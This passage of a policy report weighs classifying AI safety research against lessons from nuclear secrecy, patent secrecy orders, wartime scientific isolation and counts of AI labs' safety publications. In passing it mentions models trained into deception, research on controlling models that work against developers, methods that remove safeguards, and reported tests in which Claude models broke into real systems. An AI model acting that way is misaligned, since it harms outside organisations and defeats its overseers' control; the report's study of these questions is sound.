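
American officials also used classification to avoid embarrassment. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project injected 18 patients with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent. They did this partly for safety, to learn how much plutonium the project's workers could absorb without harm.

In April 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the Manhattan Project, ordered staff to keep secret any documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits." The reporter Eileen Welsome identified some of the patients in 1993, and a presidential advisory committee published the order in its 1995 report on the experiments. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium.

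The current executive order forbids classifying information for such reasons, but that rule does little to help patients who don't know a document exists. Secret AI research has a similar problem when an experiment affects members of the public. For example, an agency might test how well a model can persuade people who don't know they are talking to one.

### Reactor science becomes public

When the United States began its civilian nuclear program, most reactor science was classified. Congress opened the field to private companies in 1954, and in August 1955 scientists from dozens of countries, including the Soviet Union, met in Geneva and presented about a thousand papers on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Governments released a lot of reactor physics around this time, but kept weapons designs and most uranium enrichment methods secret. They could divide the subject this way because a company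 can build a safe power reactor without knowing how to build a warhead.

The Atomic Energy Commission published research on reactor accidents but was still not candid about the risks. In 1957 it published an estimate that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When an update in the mid-1960s produced much larger numbers, the commission kept it from the public until 1973, although the work was not classified. But by the early 1970s there were enough reactor experts outside the commission to challenge it. At public hearings on emergency cooling systems, the Union of Concerned Scientists questioned the commission's assumptions, and some of the government's own laboratory scientists admitted they had doubts too.

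The best example of outside criticism is the response to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed. The study used diagrams called event trees and fault trees to trace how failures of individual parts could combine into an accident, then multiplied the probabilities along each path. It estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, or about once every 200 years in a country with 100 reactors. The summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites.

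A panel of the American Physical Society reviewed the draft and found that it badly underestimated long-term cancer deaths, because it left out most of the radiation people would receive from contaminated ground. The final version raised the estimate. Criticism continued, and Congress pressed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over safety regulation, for an independent review. A group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was an advance, but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the overall estimate was too high or too low. It also criticized the summary as misleading and said that outside reviewers' comments had been handled poorly.

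In January 1979 the regulators withdrew their endorsement of the summary. Two months later, after several hundred reactor-years of American operation, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study's estimate implied only a few percent chance of a melted core by then. One accident can't disprove a probability, but this one made the critics' doubts about the estimate's uncertainty look sensible. It also made the method look better, because the study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident. Regulators then used the method more, though they had less trust in the single overall number.

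A cleared panel could have found the same mistakes, but the Lewis group existed because outsiders had read the study and complained to Congress. They could read it only because the commission had published it. AI evaluators who estimate the chance that a model will cause a disaster have far less operating experience than Rasmussen had, so their stated uncertainty probably needs this kind of checking even more.

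### The Drell panel

Nuclear weapons safety is the closest parallel to classified research on the safety of military AI. Weapon designs are Restricted Data, so only people with clearances can check whether a bomb might go off in a fire. The military is also the customer, and its requirements often conflict with safety.

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to review the arsenal. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel, and the other members were John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes of Berkeley, a longtime government adviser. The Energy Department promised full cooperation. The panel's report to the committee, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), covers standards, organization and general technical problems in a public part and assesses individual weapons in a separate classified section.

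Since 1968 the government had required that the chance of a warhead detonating prematurely in an accident be no more than one in a million. The modern electrical system met this standard with two switches called strong links. Each had less than one chance in a thousand of letting the firing signal through in an accident, so if they failed independently, the chance of both failing was less than one in a million. Another part, the weak link, was supposed to break in a fire before the strong links could fail. At the beginning of 1990, about 52% of the stockpile had this system, and only 25% had a type of explosive that was much less likely to go off in a crash and scatter plutonium. The panel warned that experiments could not confirm odds like one in a million for every possible accident.

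Better computers had also revealed new problems. In the previous three years, the laboratories had begun simulating accidental explosions in three dimensions instead of two, and found that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than the experts had believed. The public report didn't identify the warheads, but in *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, von Hippel inferred from another physicist's unclassified assessment that the problem was with artillery shells.

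The panel was most critical of how long known problems had lasted. The SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on runway alert, lacked the modern electrical system, and a fire on the aircraft could have scattered plutonium or caused a nuclear explosion.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Engineers identified ways to make stockpiled weapons safer | The government began modifying weapons in 1984 |
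| From 1974 | Repeated concerns about the SRAM-A | It stayed on alert |
| 1985 | A presidential task group called the delay distressing | Congress created a council to oversee nuclear weapons |
| 1988 | An Energy Department review group called the potential for an accident unacceptably high | A new safety committee and a study of the SRAM-A |
| May 1990 | Scientists told a Senate hearing that the SRAM-A should come off alert | The defense secretary took it off alert in June |

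Cleared experts had therefore understood the problem for about 16 years, but the missile came off alert within weeks of public testimony. The Washington Post (1990) reported that the scientists' recommendation was impromptu and appeared to surprise both responsible departments. The decision was quick partly because the end of the Cold War had made it less important to keep loaded bombers ready. The closed system could also act quickly at times, and the panel praised how fast the government had modified the artillery shells. But publicity seems to have mattered for the SRAM-A, because the earlier reviews hadn't been enough to take it off alert.

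The panel mostly blamed the reporting lines. Officers from the service that used a weapon chaired the groups reviewing its safety, and most of the members also worked for that service, so a critical finding could hurt their careers. The panel proposed a red team for every weapon, with no members from the weapon's design team. Los Alamos and Livermore would chair the reviews of each other's designs. If a disagreement persisted, the red team could take it directly to the secretaries of defense and energy. In any dispute, someone would have to prove that the weapon was safe, and a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough.

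These proposals would suit classified AI work fairly well. Several companies now have models on the Pentagon's networks, so cleared researchers from one could examine another's model before an agency relies on it. The companies would object to showing rivals their methods, which was less of a problem for two nuclear laboratories with the same government owner. An agency could partly address this objection by limiting reviewers to querying the model.

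The public part of the report also let members of Congress and people without clearances judge a difficult tradeoff without knowing how nuclear warheads work. In 1983 the Navy chose the more dangerous type of explosive for the warheads on its Trident II missile because it was lighter. The safer type would have meant a smaller explosive yield, about 10% less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight.

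The panel's public findings also let people argue with the experts. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, had written his own review for another House committee, *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*. He called the nuclear safety record perfect because no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. However, two bomber crashes in the 1960s had scattered plutonium. Von Hippel notes that Kidder and the panel largely agreed about the existing problems but differed on whether to develop completely new, safer designs. Kidder thought these would require many nuclear tests and might not be worth the cost. The weapons laboratories had an interest in the answer, since safety was then their main argument against a test ban treaty. Readers could take this into account because both reviews were public.

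By 1995 the government had resolved most of the panel's concerns, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, an assessment by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group. Much of this progress came from retiring old weapons. President George H. W. Bush had ordered the elimination of nuclear artillery shells in 1991, mainly because the Cold War was over. The Navy kept the Trident warhead's original explosive.

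The weapons program's experience suggests that cleared reviewers can largely replace public ones for finding technical faults, at least if they have full access and enough skill. But they were a poor substitute when reviewers had to get the military to act. The Drell panel did better than its predecessors partly because it worked for Congress, which controlled the budget, and published most of its conclusions. A classified panel on AI that reported only to the Pentagon would lack both advantages.

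### Telling rivals about locks

The United States also shared some weapons safety ideas with its main enemy, the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s it began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. They reduce the danger that a rogue officer or a thief could set one off. From 1962, American officials described the general idea in public, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar controls, but they kept the circuits and codes secret. Locks on Soviet weapons would protect Americans too, and knowing that the locks existed would not help anyone open one.

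Sharing the details proved harder, even with friendly countries. In the 1970s American officials used an awkward method to help France with its weapons program, including safety, without handing over designs. French scientists described their plans, and the Americans indicated whether they were on the right track. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its weapons but did not provide the locks. American law was one obstacle, and Pakistani officials also worried that American equipment might contain a hidden way to disable their bombs.

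AI developers could share a good deal in the same way. An American lab could tell a Chinese one that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive, and that a certain kind of monitoring detects the deception, without handing over its code. But Pakistan's suspicion suggests that a rival may reject a finished safety tool. A published method is easier to trust because the rival can build the tool itself.

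### How well the nuclear analogy fits AI

Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material. They note that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicized reports of terrorists or other private groups having one. They suggest that secrecy may have indirectly helped limit the spread.

The scarcity of the materials probably did more than secrecy about designs to keep others from building nuclear weapons. In 1964 Livermore asked a few physicists with new doctorates, and no access to weapons secrets, to design a bomb from public information. By 1967 they had a credible design. But they couldn't have built it without plutonium, which takes a reactor to produce and a plant to extract.

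Most AI safety methods have no comparable barrier. Once a method is public, anyone with a downloadable model and some rented computers can try it. If the method removes safeguards, secrecy might be the only barrier to its use. That makes secrecy more valuable, but it is also harder to maintain because many people could rediscover the idea.

The US government owned the early nuclear laboratories and all the fissile material in the country, so it could keep a whole field secret and later choose which parts to release. Companies and universities, by contrast, developed most AI safety research, and much of it is already public. The government can't take that knowledge back. It could still restrict what cleared researchers discover from now on. Researchers without clearance would then work without those findings and might repeat the cleared researchers' mistakes.

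The comparison works better for accidents. Every RBMK reactor had the same faulty control rods, so discovering the fault at one plant mattered at all of them. AI models from different companies can also share a weakness, because the companies train them by similar methods. After Three Mile Island, American power companies recognized that a problem at one plant could matter at others, and they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. Its inspectors visit each plant, give the owner a confidential report, and circulate the lessons of accidents to the whole industry. In 1989 operators from many countries, including the Soviet Union, founded a similar association.

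These bodies show that sharing information through a controlled channel can help safety when it reaches every operator of the same kind of machine. A similar body for AI could let labs report failures to one another without publishing every detail. It would need Chinese members to cover the leading developers, and a lab couldn't report a failure it found on a classified network until the responsible agency agreed to release the information.

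## What has been measured about secrecy and about labs' publishing

The histories of cryptography and nuclear research consist of individual cases. Economists have tried to measure the average effect of secrecy across thousands of inventions and scientific papers. Their studies are careful, but none is about AI. Other researchers have counted what AI labs publish, which is more relevant to this report, but their counts are much cruder.

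### Inventions under secrecy orders

Comparing secret inventions with open ones is a misleading way to measure the harm done by secrecy, because officials choose important inventions to keep secret. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that American patents that had spent time under secrecy orders in the Second World War later received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. A patent citation is a reference in a later patent to an earlier, related one, and economists count citations as a rough measure of follow-on work. The higher count does not show that secrecy made those inventions more influential.

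Gross got around this problem by comparing secret inventions filed early in the war with those filed late. From July 1940 the patent office could order applicants to keep an invention secret for as long as necessary. It issued about 11,200 of these orders, and at the end of November 1945 it lifted nearly all that remained, so an invention filed in 1940 might stay secret for years, while one filed in 1945 came out within months. Gross measured both groups against ordinary patents of the same class and year. The comparison is fair if officials kept to the same standard throughout the war, and Gross found little sign that they had changed it.

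The archives list 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after 1945. Among secret patents from inventors outside the government's wartime research program, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited at least once than those filed in 1940. The pattern didn't appear in patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open, which suggests that the secrecy itself caused it.

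Gross detected no effect for companies with government research contracts, or for all inventors combined. One possible reason is that contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, particularly with military suppliers.

The lost citations were mostly from patents filed three or four years later, and the gap then faded, so people did eventually take up the ideas. That delay might be tolerable for a type of synthetic rubber, but a safety method delayed by three years could come too late for several generations of AI models.

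Companies that received many secrecy orders were also less likely to patent in the affected fields afterward, and this lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest for small companies and for those without government contracts. These companies may have kept inventing but stopped filing patents. Gross thinks they did less research, because large companies could have switched to trade secrets more easily, yet the effect was weaker for them. An AI lab might similarly move staff away from safety topics that officials tend to restrict.

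Gross's study also contains evidence in favor of secrecy, because the orders seem to have worked. New technical words from the titles of secret patents stayed rare in other patents and in books until 1945, then suddenly became more common. But other wartime security measures were also in force, and word counts in books can't show what foreign spies had learned.

The citation data have two main weaknesses. Patent examiners added most of the citations in this period, so a citation shows that two inventions were similar, but not that one inventor had learned from the other. The patent office also didn't print citations until 1947, so they provide little evidence about what happened during the war. As a check, Gross traced how often later patents used new words from the titles of secret ones and found a similar pattern, though in a small sample.

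The estimate for the Cold War and the 1990s is larger. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the government had kept secret for a time under the Invention Secrecy Act. Because people can't cite a patent they can't see, the economists looked instead at the older patents that the secret ones had built on.

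De Rassenfosse and colleagues compared older patents whose later improvements were hidden by government secrecy orders with similar patents whose improvements became public. If people build on improvements they can read about, an antenna patent with a public improvement should go on to receive more citations than one with a hidden improvement. The researchers matched the older patents by technical class, filing year, whether the owner was American or foreign, and the number of citations received before the secrecy order. They used only secrecy orders that lasted more than three years. Their main sample had 505 older patents with a hidden improvement and 1,244 without one.

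While the order was in force, the older patents with a hidden improvement received about 1.35 fewer citations than the others. The average was 3.31, so the economists describe this as a 41% reduction. A statistical model designed for counts gives a 29% reduction, and when they counted later patents with similar text instead of citations, the drop was about 24% of the average. A loss of between a quarter and two-fifths is probably a fairer summary than 41%. The gap in total citations was still growing five years after the secret patents came out.

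De Rassenfosse and colleagues also ran a test on secrecy orders that lasted less than a year. At the time, patents took about two years to be granted and weren't published until then, so an order this short withheld nothing that would otherwise have been public. If the older patents in this group had also lost citations, the cause would have been something other than secrecy, but they showed no significant loss.

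Citations from defense contractors fell by about 27% of their average, while those from everyone else fell by about 72%. These percentages are the estimated losses divided by the averages that de Rassenfosse and colleagues report. Contractors may have heard about secret work through their own projects. If safety research moved into classified channels, labs with cleared staff might similarly lose much less access to it than universities and small evaluation groups.

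Both patent studies probably overstate one part of the harm that secrecy would do to safety research. A secrecy order stops an inventor from getting a patent, and often from selling the product, so it reduces the reward for inventing as well as the flow of information. Alignment researchers rarely depend on patents for their income. But they rely heavily on one another's papers, so losing the information could hurt them more than it hurt antenna designers. Officials who hide a weapon design or a method for making models more capable may also want fewer follow-on inventions, but having fewer is a loss when the method makes models safer.

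### Scientists cut off from their sources

Scientists can lose access to important work even if nobody has ordered it kept secret. After 1914, journals from enemy countries arrived late or not at all, and international conferences stopped or admitted only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures how this loss of access affected science, using papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930.

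The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85%, relative to citations of research from home. Most scientists probably didn't know about the new papers, rather than refusing to cite them out of patriotism, since they went on citing the enemy's prewar papers as before.

To separate this from the general disruption of war, Iaria and colleagues compared fields within the same country. American biochemists had depended heavily on Germany, and 32% of their citations to the best research went to work from what became the enemy side. American biologists had depended more on work done at home. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. The result held when they left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on poison gas. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied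 on foreign research had not died at an unusual rate.

The finding most relevant to AI safety is that scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers from the other side lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The most productive scientists also lost far more than the rest. So making a few of the best alignment results secret could do a lot of damage even if 95% of the papers stayed public.

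However, the 30% figure is probably too high for classification. The war cut off nearly all contact between two groups of countries for years, including visits and shared conferences. Classifying part of AI safety research would leave most of the literature open, and outside researchers could still talk to one another.

Another study looked at the effects of easier access to engineered laboratory mice. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two methods of engineering the mice. Academics who wanted to use these mice had to get a costly license and report their progress to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee. Access to mice made by a third method, called knock-out, didn't change.

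In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Murray, Aghion and colleagues compared research on the different kinds of mice before and after the agreements by tracking who cited the papers that first described 2,171 types of mice. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), most of the additional citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers came from researchers who hadn't worked with those mice before, often at new institutions. The new papers also covered more new topics, while papers on knock-out mice kept covering fewer as they aged, which is the usual pattern.

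Murray and colleagues found that the agreements didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice. A reduction would have suggested that DuPont's licenses had a benefit, because companies and universities might create fewer research tools when they can't charge for them.

An engineered mouse is more like an AI model than like a research paper, because scientists need it to do their experiments. The study is therefore better evidence about giving outsiders access to models than about publishing findings. It suggests that when only a few groups have access, they tend to keep studying the same questions, which in safety research would make shared blind spots more likely. But the agreements affected only a small minority of the mice, and everyone knew the restricted ones existed, while people may not know that a classified model exists.

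### Counting safety papers

If defense work were already pushing safety research into secret channels, labs might publish fewer safety papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the best starting point for checking this. It aims to cover every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and it reports 80, or about 31 a year.

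Of these papers, 31 were about using human feedback to train models and 19 were about interpretability. Ten were about making models reliable in unusual situations, and nine were about safety evaluations. Only one involved creating a badly behaved model in order to study it. None was mainly about controlling a model that might be working against its developer, although researchers elsewhere were studying this.

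The count leaves out research that labs released only as blog posts or never released. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons why a lab might not publish, including competition, national security and the effort of writing a paper. They also corrected their first version because an error in their code had left out some relevant papers. Small differences in method can change a count like this a lot, so it is hard to compare with later counts by other people.

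*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 255 corporate papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. These were about 20% of the 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI in its sample, compared with about 14% for academic papers. It also found that company work on alignment and on testing had accelerated. But it defines safety more broadly than the earlier count of 80 papers did, so the increase to 255 doesn't show that labs became more open. Its data also end about three months before the Pentagon announced its agreements with the four labs.

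According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on understanding models, including interpretability, fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and restricting models grew from 18% to 60%. The paper attributes the shift to the spread of chatbots. These figures cover the whole field, and a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers. The shift could matter for secrecy because the case for withholding research on how to attack or defend a safeguard is stronger than the case for withholding most interpretability work.

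### What labs disclose about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers more than safety research, scores AI companies each year on 100 questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data came from and how they test for risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The average in 2023 was 37.

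Part of this drop comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition used new questions and added several companies, including xAI, which scored 14. But companies that were also in the 2024 edition generally scored lower too, and some stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. If the Pentagon's agreements had caused the decline, the scores of the companies that signed them should have fallen furthest.

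| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Pentagon prototype agreement in summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | No |
| Anthropic | −5 | Yes |
| Google | −6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | −29 | No |
| Mistral | −37 | No |

The three companies with agreements lost about 8 points on average, and the other three lost about 23. Six companies are too few to show that defense work makes a lab more open, and the ones without these agreements may have had other military customers. The timing is also wrong for testing the agreements' effect. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the index scored Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, which all came out before the July announcement, and the companies had made many of the relevant decisions by then.

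The most useful findings for safety are about testing. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose some results of risk evaluations, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on standard tests of responsible AI.

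Gaps in labs' safety disclosures existed before the agreements. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, March 2025) reviewed the disclosures of leading labs and found that labs rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards, and that reported results were often too vague to guide policy. Both tests are necessary because a model that looks safe with a filter could be dangerous if someone removes the filter. The paper proposes that labs report both results to approved government bodies, which would allow some of this information to stay out of public view.

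At least one measure of openness, the publication of safety frameworks, went up. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. But these frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks, and a company can publish a detailed one while saying little about what its tests found.

### Commercial secrecy and the 2025 contracts

Google DeepMind is an example of why a drop in publishing is hard to attribute to defense work. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its rules for releasing research, including a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Current and former staff said the aim was to protect Google's competitive position. The report came out about three months before the Pentagon announced its agreement with Google. Someone comparing the company's papers from 2024 and 2026 could easily attribute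 the effect of the commercial rules to the defense contract.

Labs' commercial reasons for secrecy are also getting stronger. As AI Frontiers points out, a lab with a model that speeds up its own research has little reason to share that model with competitors. Such capable models may also make the lab more attractive to the military. Secrecy and defense work would then increase together, even if neither caused the other.

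The patent and mouse studies could deal with similar problems because they had comparison groups, and a good study of AI labs would need one too. It would count safety papers and capability papers at each lab every month, for several years before and after the agreements. If competition were the main cause, both kinds of paper should decline, including at labs without defense contracts. If defense work were the main cause, safety papers should decline mainly at defense-linked labs and on subjects that their cleared researchers study.

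Even that study would face difficulties. Four of the leading developers received agreements at nearly the same time, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with. Papers often appear months after the research, so some of the work labs published in late 2025 was finished before the agreements. Early spending on at least one agreement, OpenAI's, was also small. A study of papers from 2025 would also miss what may have been the more important change, in 2026, when several labs agreed to put their models on classified networks.

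None of the data described here shows a change that began with the 2025 agreements, but this is weak evidence that the agreements had no effect. Both counts of company papers end before the agreements, and the index scored models released before them.

The labs' reports on their own failures are better evidence that defense work and openness can coexist. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in six months after agreeing to put its models on classified networks. While Anthropic was fighting in court over its exclusion from Pentagon work, it also published detailed reports in 2026 about Claude models that had broken into real systems during tests. These reports gave critics, and potentially government buyers, reasons to distrust the companies' models.

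These disclosures don't show that the labs would be equally open about every failure. The break-ins happened in the companies' own unclassified tests and affected outside organizations, which might have discovered and announced them anyway. If a model misbehaved on a military network and harmed nobody outside it, the lab would face less pressure to publish and might not be allowed to. Outsiders can't tell what share of all incidents the labs report.

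### Who would be shut out

If important safety research became classified, many of the people now doing it could not continue, because clearances are generally limited to US citizens. *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), from the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, about 38% had earned their first degree in China, 37% in the United States, and the rest elsewhere.

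Not all of the 63% would be ineligible, since a first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship and some of these researchers have since become Americans. Naturalized citizens can get clearances, although close family abroad may slow the process or lead to a refusal. The figures also cover AI research in general, and safety teams may have a different mix. Export controls would exclude fewer people because they don't shut out permanent residents.

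Some eligible researchers would refuse to take part. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in autumn 2019 and found overwhelming opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Respondents objected much less to other military work, such as logistics. Many also accept some limits on publication, since a strong majority thought that AI institutions should review papers for possible harms before publishing them.

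Attitudes in industry looked fairly favorable too. Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed about 160 American AI professionals for *Cool Projects* (2020), and most felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. But someone willing to accept Pentagon funding may still not want a security clearance, which carries lifelong duties.

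If 40% of a safety team aren't citizens and a quarter of the rest refuse to do classified work, only 45% of the team would be left to do it, even if all of them passed a background check. Both figures are assumptions, and a lab could hire replacements or limit classified work to a few projects. The surveys are also too old to show how many researchers would refuse today, since both came out before ChatGPT and before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which may have changed many researchers' minds about military work.
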